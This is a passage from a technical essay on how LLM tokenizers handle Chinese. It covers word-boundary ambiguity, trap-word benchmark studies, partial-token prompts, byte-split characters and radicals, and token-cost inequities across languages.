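Some boundaries are also uncertain because the sentence can be divided into words in more than one way. *汉语词法分析和句法分析技术综述* (Liu 2002), a survey of Chinese word and sentence analysis, distinguishes covering from overlapping ambiguities. In a covering ambiguity, the same string can be one word or two. 马上 means "at once" in 我马上就来 ("I'm coming at once") but "on the horse" in 他从马上下来 ("he got down from the horse"). In an overlapping ambiguity, a character could belong to the word before it or the word after it. 有意见 may be 有/意见 ("have an objection") or 有意/见 ("intend to see"). Overlapping ambiguities make up more than 85 percent of the cases.

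Liu's most extreme example, a sentence about the highways department and standing water on Liberation Avenue, contains the ten characters 治理解放大道路面积水, in which every pair of neighbouring characters is a word. The intended division is 治理/解放/大道/路面/积水 ("deal with / liberation / avenue / road surface / standing water"). Moving every boundary by one character gives 理解/放大/道路/面积 ("understand / enlarge / road / area"), with one character left over at each end.

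A shorter example is 乒乓球拍卖完了. 球拍 means "bat" and 拍卖 means "auction", and both need the character 拍.

| Cut | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 乒乓球拍 / 卖 / 完 / 了 | The table-tennis bats are sold out |
| 乒乓球 / 拍卖 / 完 / 了 | The table-tennis ball auction is over |

The order of a BPE tokenizer's merges determines which of the two it produces. Suppose a tokenizer starts from characters, and its training data contains 拍卖 900 times and 球拍 300 times. It then learns the merge 拍+卖 before 球+拍. The table compares this tokenizer with one that learned the two merges in the opposite order. Both also have 乒+乓 at the beginning of their merge lists and 乒乓+球 and 乒乓+球拍 at the end.

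| Step | 拍+卖 comes first | 球+拍 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 乒+乓 | 乒乓 球 拍 卖 完 了 | 乒乓 球 拍 卖 完 了 |
| The earlier of the two merges | 乒乓 球 拍卖 完 了 | 乒乓 球拍 卖 完 了 |
| The later of the two merges | no effect | no effect |
| 乒乓+球 or 乒乓+球拍 | 乒乓球 拍卖 完 了 | 乒乓球拍 卖 完 了 |

The two tokenizers have the same vocabulary and differ only in which merge is applied to 拍. Business news often mentions auctions, so a tokenizer trained on web pages would probably learn 拍卖 first. It would then split the sentence according to the auction reading even on a notice in a sports shop, because BPE applies its merges regardless of the surrounding text.

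Other algorithms have the same weakness but may choose differently. With this vocabulary, WordPiece's longest-match rule would always choose the bats. The Shandong slides show the rule failing on 他是研究生物化学的一位科学家 ("he is a scientist who studies biochemistry"). The longest match after 是 ("is") is 研究生 ("graduate student"), so the rest of "biochemistry" is split into 物化 and 学.

The Digital Orientalist ran several real tokenizers on the sentence by Dung Kai-cheung about a man who studied technology and didn't believe in supernatural things. Three segmenters (jieba, spaCy and THULAC) performed well on it. The language models' tokenizers did not:

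| Tokenizer | Misplaced tokens | Intended words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama family | 的事 | 的 / 事物 (particle / "things") |
| DeepSeek | 他不, 的事物 | 他 / 不 ("he" / "not"), 的 / 事物 |
| ChatLM-mini-Chinese | 学科 | 学 / 科技 ("study" / "technology") |

Llama's tokenizer learned to merge 的+事 before 事+物, and ChatLM's learned to merge 学+科 before 科+技. DeepSeek's boundaries are the least serious problem, because its tokens join complete words and a model can learn that 他不 means "he doesn't". Llama's boundary splits the word 事物, and ChatLM's creates a different word, 学科, which means "academic discipline".

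### How often the boundary is in doubt

The Shandong slides cite a 1987 count of 518 overlapping and 42 covering ambiguities in 48,092 characters of scientific and academic text, or about 1.2 ambiguities per 100 characters.

Nearly all of these ambiguities are easy to resolve. Liu describes a study of 100 million characters in which the 4,619 most frequent overlapping strings accounted for 59 percent of all occurrences. Of those strings, 4,279 had only one reading in real text. By 2002, segmenters that analyzed just three words at a time cut more than 98 percent of words correctly, excluding words missing from the dictionary. *现代汉语通用分词系统中歧义切分的实用技术*, a paper on a general-purpose segmenter, reports 99 percent on overlapping strings from the *People's Daily* with a set of rules and a list of exceptions. In another sample in the slides, taken from 418 internet sentences, only 2 of 120 segmentation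 errors came from ambiguity. The rest came from names, numbers and words missing from the dictionary.

A little context is therefore usually enough to find the right boundary. BPE doesn't use any, but the language model that receives its tokens has the whole text.

### Sentences built to mislead a tokenizer

In *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) tested whether models use that context. They built a dataset called ADT, in which each item is a sentence and a question about it. In the sentence, the end of one word and the beginning of the next form a third word that is in some model's vocabulary. The researchers call this third word the trap word.

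One of the sentences is 多吃葡萄牙会疼, "eating a lot of grapes makes your teeth hurt". The adjacent words 葡萄 ("grapes") and 牙 ("teeth") together also spell 葡萄牙, "Portugal". The question is what the sentence warns against. Another sentence begins 客户端起杯子, "the client raised a glass", where the first three characters also spell 客户端, "client software".

The researchers wrote 44 Chinese items by hand, eleven for each of four vocabularies (ChatGLM3, Baichuan2, Yi and Qwen), and 14 English ones for the vocabularies of Llama 3 and Mixtral. They produced another 231 Chinese items semi-automatically. A program searched Qwen's Chinese tokens for pairs of words that form a trap word where they meet, and found 1.76 million pairs. GPT-4 wrote sentences and questions for 8,000 of these. The researchers kept the items in which the trap word appeared as a token both in the sentence and in a model's answer, and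 selected the final 231 by hand from the 894 that remained.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for some of the models.

| Model | Hand-written, Chinese | Hand-written, English | Semi-automatic, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 64 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 57 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61 | 64 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-max | 89 | – | 32 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 64 | – | 22 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 80 | – | 40 |
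| Qwen-7B | 91 | – | 80 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 98 | – | 68 |

These rates don't estimate how often models misread Chinese, because the researchers looked for sentences that cause errors, and the filter for the semi-automatic part favoured items that a model had already answered wrongly. Similarly, among the hand-written items, ChatGLM3, Baichuan2, Yi and Qwen-7B each failed all eleven made from its own vocabulary.

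The scores are also rather unstable. Qwen-7B got 80 percent of the semi-automatic items wrong on the researchers' own computers and 69 percent wrong through an online service. Baichuan2 got 64 percent wrong on the researchers' computers and 72 percent wrong through the service. Each model presumably used the same tokenizer in both tests.

English does about as badly as Chinese in the table only because the researchers left spaces out of the English items. One item has "movestable" for "moves table", which a tokenizer may cut into "move" and "stable". Pretokenization prevents this error when the space is present. The English items are in effect typing errors, whereas the Chinese sentences follow normal spelling. There are also only 14 English items, so a single answer changes the score by 7 points.

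### From a wrong boundary to a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues conclude that bad tokenization causes the wrong answers. That follows only if the sentence has one correct reading, the tokenizer puts a token across a word boundary in that reading, the model cannot recover from this, and nothing else explains the error.

Most of the sentences have one sensible reading, but not all. One is about a football fan who goes to matches to 助威尼斯足球队, and the question asks which team he supports. The intended cut is 助威/尼斯 ("cheer on / Nice"), but 助/威尼斯 ("help / Venice") can also be defended, since 助威 doesn't normally take a direct object. Some sentences are ambiguous on their own. 美国会不同意 means either "the US will not agree" or "the US Congress does not agree", and only the surrounding text can settle which, so no tokenizer could cut such a sentence correctly every time.

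Other items have only one reading, but it is hard to find. 主任何时候机去啊 is supposed to mean "when is the director going to wait for his flight?", and contains 任何 ("any") and 时候 ("time") as traps. Few people would write the sentence that way, and many would have to read it twice. Wang and colleagues didn't test human readers on the questions, so it is unclear how much of the error rate reflects a weakness specific to models.

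The evidence for the second condition is good. Anyone can check the condition by running the tokenizer, and the filter on the semi-automatic items did so for one model.

The claim that a model can't recover from wrongly cut tokens has much less support, and the best evidence against it comes from the study itself. Qwen-7B and Qwen1.5-72B have the same Chinese vocabulary, but the smaller model failed 80 percent of the semi-automatic items and the larger one 40 percent. Wang and colleagues found that on the items only the larger model got right, both models had received the same wrongly cut tokens. The larger model must have inferred the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

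A language model constantly receives tokens with several meanings, such as "bank" in English or 马上 in Chinese, and has to choose one from context. It can treat 葡萄牙 the same way if it knows which characters the token contains, and other research suggests that large models do learn this. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, cut texts at random into unusual but valid sequences of tokens and found that models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4 percent of their performance across 20 benchmarks. This shows that models tolerate odd boundaries in general, but it is weaker evidence that they can handle misleading tokens such as 葡萄牙, because random cuts mostly break tokens into smaller pieces and don't suggest a wrong word.

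The errors may also have causes other than the tokens. Qwen1.5-72B failed all eleven hand-written items based on Qwen's vocabulary but only 40 percent of the semi-automatic items based on the same vocabulary. Wang and colleagues attribute the general difference between the two sets to the simpler, more regular sentences that GPT-4 wrote for the semi-automatic one. If so, sentence difficulty matters a great deal. The four models that failed every item made from their own vocabulary also failed 117 of the 132 made from the other three vocabularies. All four vocabularies probably contain the common trap words, but it is equally possible that the sentences are confusing with any tokenizer.

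A direct test would be to run the same model on the same sentence twice, once with 葡萄牙 as one token and once with 葡萄 and 牙 as separate tokens. If the model made far fewer errors on the second version, the boundary would be the cause. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The newest models they tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-max, are also long out of date. Later studies cover ambiguity in general rather than word boundaries. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, collected 900 ambiguous sentences and asked models to tell them from unambiguous ones. On a scale where guessing scores about 50 and a perfect result is 100, DeepSeek-R1 scored 63 and the largest Qwen3 model scored 43. With similar examples in the prompt, they scored 87 and 74. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding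 in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 on 5,712 sentences. These models also had trouble detecting ambiguity, though step-by-step reasoning helped. They tended to favour the dominant reading.

In many of these sentences, the word boundaries are clear. One of Wu and colleagues' examples is 这个门没有锁, which means either that the door has no lock or that nobody locked it. The words are the same in both readings, so the tokenizer can't cause a mistake. Even if a model received every character separately, a preference for the more familiar reading could also make it read 葡萄牙 as "Portugal" instead of "grapes" and "teeth". The ADT results therefore show that such sentences mislead models, but not how much of the effect comes from the tokenizer.

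### Prompts that end inside a token

The evidence is much stronger when a model has to continue a text that stops in the middle of a token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem. For the English prompt "natural language processin", Llama 3.2 gave the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. In training, the model always received "processing" as a single token. It saw the tokens "process" and "in" together only when other text followed, so it learned that "g" was unlikely after them.

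In general, the problem can arise whenever

tokens(prompt) + tokens(continuation) ≠ tokens(prompt + continuation).

English writers can avoid this problem by ending the prompt after a complete word, with no trailing space. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model has learned "I" followed by " like", with the space as part of the second token, so a prompt that ends in a space leads to an unfamiliar sequence.

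A Chinese prompt that stops at the end of a word can still end inside a token. For example, 是一个 ("is a") is one token in Qwen 3's vocabulary, so a prompt that ends in 是 ("is") ends inside a token if the next word is 一个 ("a"). Xu and colleagues compared seven tokenizers with the word boundaries that the segmenter Jieba found in 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia entries. The share of boundaries that fell inside a token was 14 percent for Gemma, 20 for Qwen 3, 23 for DeepSeek V3 and 25 for both Llama 3 and Hunyuan, a model from Tencent. The exact figures depend on what Jieba treats as a word and on its mistakes. *Segment First or Comprehend First?* notes that a simple segmenter like Jieba may cut 武汉市长 ("the mayor of Wuhan") into 武汉市 ("Wuhan city") and 长 ("long").

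The number of Chinese tokens in a tokenizer's vocabulary doesn't predict the rate. Hunyuan has 45,131 Chinese tokens and Llama 3 has 4,301. The Llama 3 count also confirms that the figure of 43,000 reported elsewhere came from a misplaced decimal point.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a Chinese sentence and supplied the beginning of the answer, which always ended at a word boundary but inside a token. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 15 percent of 2,304 cases. When they shortened the supplied part to the previous token boundary, accuracy rose to 94 percent, even though the model had less of the answer to work from. On average, the correct next token was about 1,800 times less likely at the word boundary than at the token boundary. Larger models did no better than small ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models learn their tokenizer's patterns more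 thoroughly and therefore give 一个 a lower probability after a separate 是.

Unlike the ADT study, this experiment changes only the boundary and keeps the sentence and the model the same, so there is little doubt that the boundary is the cause. The result is also consistent with the finding that models cope with randomly cut text, because the models in that study had to understand an unusual sequence of tokens, while here they have to produce one.

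The harm to ordinary writing is smaller than the low accuracy suggests. After 它是 ("it is"), Qwen3-32B skipped 一个 ("a") and wrote 群岛 ("archipelago"), which is still correct Chinese. After 它经常出现 ("it often appears"), it wrote 于 instead of 在, and both mean "in". These count as errors in a copying task, but a reader might not notice them in an essay. Chat programs mostly avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. The problem mainly affects programs that continue a user's own text, such as autocompletion.

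The software that runs a model can also correct for the problem. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and allows only continuations that begin with the removed text. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the Chinese sentences to 99 percent, but reached only 83 percent in German, where long compounds cause similar trouble and removing one token may not be enough. ByteSampler, a method from 2025, considers every sequence of tokens that could cover the prompt. It reached 100 percent in both languages and required about one additional run of the model per prompt. DeepSeek V3's developers tried to address the problem during training by randomly splitting some tokens that combine several punctuation marks. They published no test of the effect, and the method does not split tokens like 是一个.

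## Chinese characters split into bytes

A tokenizer can also split a character that has no token of its own, and the number of such characters depends on the vocabulary. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, ran the 4,895 characters in a database of simplified Chinese through three tokenizers. GPT-4's split 89 percent of them, Llama 3's 64 percent and GPT-4o's 57 percent. About 530 of the characters have their own token in GPT-4's vocabulary, about 1,790 in Llama 3's and about 2,090 in GPT-4o's. Qwen's tokenizer very rarely splits a character.

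Some of Haslett's examples show what the models receive. Square brackets again mark a token of several bytes.

| Character | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 吗 (question particle) | [229 144] 151 | 吗 | 吗 |
| 茶 ("tea") | [232 140] 182 | 茶 | 茶 |
| 茎 ("stem") | [232 140] 142 | [232 140] 142 | [232 140] 142 |
| 骆 ("camel") | 233 170 134 | [233 170] 134 | [233 170] 134 |

GPT-4 had no token even for 吗, which ends a large share of everyday questions. The newer vocabularies have tokens for the common characters, so they split much less of an ordinary text than the percentages above suggest, because those percentages count each character once, regardless of how often it is used. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of characters in Chinese text that Qwen3.8 receives without resorting to bytes at 99.4 percent.

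The missing characters are the ones that were rare in the tokenizer's training data. All three tokenizers in the table split 骆, which is also the surname Luo. Characters from given names, classical texts and written Cantonese may also be split, though published counts rarely separate these groups. Whether traditional characters are split depends on how much text from Taiwan and Hong Kong the developers collected. Some Cantonese characters, such as 𨋢 (*lip*, "lift"), are outside Unicode's main block and take four bytes rather than the usual three.

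A tokenizer with byte fallback always splits a character missing from its vocabulary into single bytes, while a byte-level tokenizer usually has a token for the character's first two bytes. Llama 3's byte-level tokenizer split only three of the 4,895 characters into three single bytes.

### Bytes and radicals

The fragments are less arbitrary than they look. Most Chinese characters combine a component that hints at the meaning with one that hints at the pronunciation. Dictionaries traditionally sort characters under 214 components called radicals, and the radical is usually the part that hints at the meaning. 鲤 (lǐ, "carp") consists of the radical 鱼 ("fish") and 里, which is also pronounced lǐ. 鲨 (shā, "shark") consists of the same radical and 沙, also pronounced shā. Their bytes differ only at the end:

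| Character | Bytes | In hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| 鲤 | 233 178 164 | E9 B2 A4 |
| 鲨 | 233 178 168 | E9 B2 A8 |

Unicode's main block of Chinese characters is ordered like a dictionary, by radical and then by the number of remaining strokes. The third byte of a character holds only the last six bits of its code point, so characters with the same first two bytes share a group of 64 consecutive code points. The group that begins with 233 178 lies entirely within the fish radical. After these two bytes, a model could learn to expect a character for a fish or something related to fish, but none of the three bytes indicates pronunciation. Carp (鲤) and shark (鲨) are only four places apart because their remaining parts, 里 and 沙, have seven strokes each.

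The characters under one radical often end partway through a group of 64, however. The group that begins with 233 170 starts with 40 characters under 马 ("horse"), including 骆 ("camel"), and continues with 24 under 骨 ("bone"), including 骶 ("tailbone"). 骆 and 骶 therefore share their first two bytes but have different radicals. The first 20 characters under 马 are in the previous group, so 驸 ("extra horse") has the same radical as 骆 but a different second byte.

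A shared first byte means much less. 鞘 ("sheath"), under the leather radical, begins with 233 just as 骆 and 鲤 do. Haslett measured how often two characters have the same radical:

| Pairs of characters | Same radical |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2% |
| Same first byte | 11% |
| Same first two bytes | 84% |
| Same first token, GPT-4 | 70% |
| Same first token, Llama 3 | 92% |
| Same first token, GPT-4o | 94% |

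GPT-4's figure is lower because its first token is often a single byte, as with 骆. The other two figures are above 84 percent, probably because the comparison includes only split characters. These are mostly rare, and many rare characters have radicals shared by many characters, such as fish and grass, which fill whole groups.

### How shared tokens affect judgements of meaning

Haslett tested whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 use this pattern, and whether it misleads them. He paired each test character with four others of roughly similar frequency. These were GPT-4o's partners for 骆:

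| | Same first token | Different first token |
|---|---|---|
| Same radical | 骐 ("spotted horse") | 驸 ("extra horse") |
| Different radical | 骶 ("tailbone") | 隼 ("falcon") |

Because each tokenizer splits different characters, each model had its own set: 5,144 pairs for GPT-4, 816 for Llama 3 and 520 for GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, Haslett asked the models whether two characters contained the same radical. In the second, the models rated how similar the two characters' meanings were, from 1 ("totally unrelated") to 5 ("very similar"), and the prompt didn't mention radicals. For the two GPT models, Haslett averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For 骆 and 驮 (a pack animal's load), GPT-4 assigned a probability of 0.65 to a rating of 4 and 0.29 to a rating of 5, and the average over all five ratings was 4.22. In the third experiment, Haslett showed the models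 five characters, four of which shared both a first token and a radical, and asked which one was unlike the others.

The table shows how much a shared first token and a shared radical each changed the answers. The estimates control for how similar the characters' usual contexts are, so they don't simply reflect related meanings.

| Measure | What the characters share | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
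| Answering "same radical" | first token | +22 points | +54 points | +43 points |
| | radical | +57 points | +37 points | +19 points |
| Similarity rating (1 to 5) | first token | uncertain | +0.26 | +0.74 |
| | radical | uncertain | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Being chosen as odd one out | first token | −29 points | −46 points | −43 points |
| | radical | −45 points | −22 points | −24 points |

For GPT-4's ratings, the published table lists the same effect (0.59) for tokens and radicals but very different test statistics (70 and 28), so at least one number must be a misprint. Both effects are clearly positive.

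In all three experiments, all three models treated characters as more alike when they shared a first token. When asked directly about radicals, GPT-4o and Llama 3 even answered "yes" more often for pairs that shared only the first token, such as the characters for "camel" and "tailbone", than for pairs that shared only the radical, such as "camel" and "extra horse". These two models' tokenizers split only the rarer characters, so their test sets contained less familiar characters, and Haslett therefore doesn't conclude that they are more easily misled than GPT-4.

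His explanation is that the models have learned something about radicals, presumably from texts that discuss them, and use a clue that usually works where that knowledge is missing. He leaves open whether the fragments influence the model each time it reads a character or only influenced what it learned about the character in training. The effect isn't limited to Chinese. In twelve European languages, he gave the models five words with the same grammatical ending, one of which had a different last token. For example, "whimpering" ends in the token "pering" for GPT-4, while "fermenting" ends in "ing". GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the different token 34 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao also found, in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, that GPT-4o and Llama 3 overrate the similarity of words that share tokens in 17 languages.

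### Whether the fragments help or mislead

The experiments understate how reliable a shared first token is as a clue to meaning. Half of the pairs with a shared first token were chosen to have different radicals, compared with only 6 percent of such pairs among all the characters that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits. If a character such as 鲀 ("pufferfish") is rare in a model's training data, treating it as similar to characters with the same first token, such as those for carp and shark, will usually be correct. The experiments also showed each character alone, and Haslett expects a weaker effect in sentences, where the surrounding words help to settle the meaning.

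Even a correct guess about the radical may reveal little about meaning. For example, 骄 ("arrogant") has the horse radical. In *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, Haslett and Cai (2025) compared words in 41 languages and found that words that share a token tend to be related in meaning. But for Chinese words, sharing a GPT-4 token predicted related meaning no better than sharing a string of bytes of the same length. GPT-4o's tokens did better on one of two measures.

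Haslett argues that giving every character its own token would not solve the problem, because it hides the bytes that indicate the radical. He compared pairs of characters that are each a single token with pairs of characters that are each split into three single-byte tokens. When two characters had the same radical, GPT-4 gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.22 for whole characters and 0.99 for split ones. GPT-4o's averages were 0.43 and almost 1, though only 17 such split pairs were available. Both models were also better at finding the odd one out among split characters.

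These large differences don't show that the models have learned more about split characters. Two split characters with the same radical nearly always begin with the same byte, and often with the same two, so a model can answer "yes" by comparing tokens. This shortcut fails on camel and tailbone. Haslett accepts that shared tokens may explain the advantage and regards this as the value of short tokens. Shared tokens help a model compare two characters, but a model also has to identify a character's radical and its meaning.

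### What models know about the parts of characters

Models do worse when they have to work with the components themselves. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) tested eleven open models with up to 70 billion parameters on splitting characters into components and assembling characters from them. For instance, 晚 ("evening") consists of 日 ("sun") on the left and 免 ("avoid") on the right. The largest Qwen 2.5 model tested did best, correctly splitting 16 percent of characters and assembling 23 percent. No other model exceeded 4 percent on the first task or 12 percent on the second. The models scored higher, 55 to 81 percent, when they only had to say whether a character contained a given component, but guessing would score about 50 percent.

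The characters in that test came from translated children's stories. Most of them are common, so the newer vocabularies probably have single tokens for them, and the models could learn their components only from texts that describe characters. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a test of spoken conversation in Mandarin, found that speech models also lack awareness of characters' components and structure, which the sound of a word doesn't reveal.

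Zhang and colleagues came close to directly testing what bytes contribute, using a newer model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. They removed every token longer than one byte and continued training the model on Chinese and English text. The resulting model receives every Chinese character as separate bytes. They then asked the original and modified models about single characters, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

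| Question about a character | Qwen3.8 | Byte version | Qwen3.8, reasoning | Byte version, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical | 71.5 | 76.5 | 72 | 64 |
| Number of strokes | 63 | 47 | 69 | 34 |
| Pronunciation | 98 | 91.5 | 99 | 88 |
| Which of four characters sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 | 99 | 88 |

If the bytes revealed the radical, the byte version should have clearly led on the first question. It scored 5 points higher without reasoning and 8 points lower with it, but neither gap means much with only 100 or 200 questions per test. The byte version did worse on everything else. Zhang and colleagues think it had not finished relearning, from three bytes, what it had previously learned about each character. A model trained on bytes from the start might do better. But Qwen3.8 could already identify the radical of most characters while receiving nearly all of them whole, so a model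 can learn radicals without seeing the bytes.

Splitting rare characters also doesn't stop a good model from reproducing them. Zhang and colleagues had both models twice copy a list of 12,126 characters, including 4,021 traditional forms. Qwen3.8 got three of its 24,252 copies wrong, and the byte version got one wrong. In two of its three errors, Qwen3.8 replaced a rare character with a similar-looking one.

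### Broken characters in the output

To write 茎, GPT-4o has to produce the token [232 140] and then the token 142, but nothing in the vocabulary forces the second to follow the first. Firestone and colleagues proved that any vocabulary with a token that isn't valid UTF-8 on its own can produce invalid text, because a model can output that token by itself. This includes vocabularies with byte fallback, whose single-byte tokens from 128 upwards are not valid UTF-8 on their own. Most software displays an invalid piece as �, the replacement character.

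Good models seldom produce invalid byte sequences, and neither model in the copying test produced any. Broken characters on screen often come from the software around the model. Chat programs show text while the model is still writing. If a program converts each token to text as it arrives, [232 140] becomes � and 142 becomes another �, and joining the two can't bring back 茎. Holding back incomplete bytes until the rest of the character arrives fixes this. Firestone and colleagues traced this bug through four widely used programs for running models: Hugging Face's TGI, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang.

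Programs that force a model's output to follow a grammar can fail for a related reason. SynCode, for example, checked whole characters and crashed on all 100 examples of a task that asked for an emoji. After Firestone and colleagues rewrote it to check bytes, the crashes stopped and the model chose the right emoji in 62 of the 100 examples.

The risk grows with the number of steps per character. The byte version of Qwen3.8 generates each Chinese character in three steps, and chat programs usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a wrong pick can produce a valid but wrong character. In trials, Zhang and colleagues saw a multiplication sign turn into a geometric shape with the same first byte. Similarly, a wrong last byte could turn the character for "carp" into the one for "shark". A filter can block bytes that would make the text invalid, but it can't detect these valid but wrong characters.

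In one trial, the filter lagged one step behind the model, so after the first byte of each character it blocked the bytes that would have completed the character. The output was almost entirely replacement characters, and for a while the researchers believed that their model had not learned to write Chinese.

Incomplete characters can also cause errors when a model reads text. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that incomplete tokens, which contain part of a character, made up about 1 percent of each of five vocabularies, far less than in the small Japanese-English vocabularies of 2019. Models often failed to repeat unusual strings in which two of these tokens complete each other's characters, even when both tokens were common in training. When the researchers split the same strings at character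 boundaries instead, four of the five models failed much less often, so the incomplete tokens must have caused most of those models' failures. Ordinary Chinese writing rarely contains such strings, because the ones in the test mixed characters from different scripts.

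## How many tokens each language needs, and what that costs

A tokenizer that splits characters into bytes produces more tokens. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, so the same message can cost several times as much in one language as in another. The extra tokens also slow down the answer and take up room in the context window, which limits how much text a model can work with at once.

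### Tokens per word, per character and per translation

Most comparisons of languages use one of these measures:

fertility = tokens / words

characters per token = characters / tokens

token premium = tokens in one language / tokens in the English version of the same text

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, introduced the token premium. They also printed the tokens that GPT-4's tokenizer produces for a greeting in English, Portuguese and Italian, which is enough to calculate all the measures:

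| Greeting | Words | Characters | Tokens | Fertility | Characters per token | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a great day! | 4 | 17 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Tenha um ótimo dia! | 4 | 19 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Vi auguro una buona giornata! | 5 | 29 | 9 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The Italian greeting has fewer tokens per word (lower fertility) and more characters per token than the Portuguese one, but it takes more tokens in total because it is one word and ten characters longer. Only the premium compares what two customers would pay for the same message in each language.

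A low premium can also be misleading. For example, a tokenizer that replaces characters with an "unknown" token produces fewer tokens but loses those characters. Petrov and colleagues therefore excluded every language in which a tokenizer lost more than a tenth of the characters. For FlanT5, a Google model, this removed 42 percent of the languages.

Another problem with fertility in Chinese and Japanese is that it depends on how the text is segmented into words. A web page of 1,000 Chinese characters takes about 650 tokens with DeepSeek's tokenizer. Suppose one segmenter finds 600 words on the page, and another finds only 550 because it keeps frequent combinations like 关门 ("close the door") together. The fertility is 1.08 with the first and 1.18 with the second, although the token count and the bill are the same. Chinese fertility can even fall below 1, since a token like DeepSeek's 他不 ("he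 doesn't") covers two words. English tokens rarely cover more than one word because pretokenization splits the text at spaces.

### Why Japanese seems 56 times as expensive

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is meaningless for these languages without a segmenter. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenizers in 15 languages and found that GPT-2 averaged 91.1 tokens per word in Japanese and 1.6 in English, a 56-fold difference.

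The figure of 91 tokens per Japanese word is inflated because the study's fertility measure counts words by splitting text at spaces, and Japanese has hardly any. Nearly all Japanese characters have three bytes, and GPT-2's tokenizer produces at most one token per byte, so 91 tokens cover at least 30 characters, which is a clause or a whole sentence. Chiu mentions this difficulty for Thai but attributes the Japanese figure to characters being split into bytes. That splitting does contribute, but Petrov and colleagues measured a Japanese premium of only 3.0 on translated sentences with the same tokenizer, so most of the factor of 56 comes from the missing spaces.

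The summary of *TokLens* adds that newer tokenizers such as Gemma 2's have reduced the gap to under 4. That figure is a ratio of tokens per character (3.7), so the comparison switches measures halfway. Gemma 2 still needs 37 tokens per word for Japanese and 1.4 for English, a ratio of 26.

Even the ratios per character need some caution. The study reports that GPT-2 uses 14.9 times as many tokens per character for Russian as for English. None of the study's tokenizers averages more than 5.2 characters per token in English, so this ratio would mean at least 2.9 tokens per Russian character. But a Cyrillic letter has only two bytes, and GPT-2 uses at most one token per byte. Perhaps the Russian sample was longer than the English one, although both were meant to have about 50,000 characters.

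### The first broad measurement

Petrov and colleagues avoided these difficulties by using translations. They ran 17 tokenizers on FLORES-200, in which human translators rendered the same 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia into 200 languages. These are some of the premiums for OpenAI's tokenizers:

| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1.94 | 1.48 |
| German | 2.14 | 1.58 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.21 | 1.91 |
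| Japanese | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| Vietnamese | 4.54 | 2.45 |
| Standard Arabic | 4.40 | 3.04 |
| Burmese | 16.89 | 11.70 |
| Odia (eastern India) | 13.38 | 12.48 |
| Santali (eastern India) | 12.86 | 12.80 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 18.76 | 15.05 |

GPT-4's vocabulary is twice the size of GPT-2's, but languages benefited very unevenly. The Chinese premium fell by 40 percent and the Vietnamese premium by almost half, while Santali didn't benefit at all. New entries go mostly to languages that already have plenty of text in the tokenizer-training data. Arnett et al. likewise found that a larger vocabulary alone doesn't reduce premiums (*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, 2025).

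One of the Shan words for "you" shows how a premium of 15 comes about. It consists of a consonant with three marks attached. Unicode encodes the four separately, and GPT-4's tokenizer turns them into nine tokens, compared with one for the English "you".

With every tokenizer in the study, some languages needed at least four times as many tokens as others for the same text. This was true even for models that read raw bytes and have no learned vocabulary that could favour some languages, because the same text takes more than four times as many bytes in UTF-8 in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese.

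### The gap in 2026

The extremes have narrowed little since then. CLEAR, a research alliance that studies how fairly AI treats different languages, published *The Tokenizer Tax* in September 2026. Among the 20 languages most used on the internet, the one that needed the most tokens took 1.5 to 5 times as many as the one that needed the fewest, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the magazine Rest of World. Across 200 languages, the ratio reached 17 in one model. This isn't directly comparable with the 15 for Shan, because the baseline here is the language that needed the fewest tokens, which may not be English.

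*Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) measured token premiums for 31 languages on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, correcting for unknown tokens. It compared seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024. For Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script, the premium was as high as 10 with the older tokenizers and 6.8 with the newest commercial one. Indigenous languages of South America, which use the Latin alphabet, had premiums of 1.6 to 2.7 with tokenizers meant for worldwide use.

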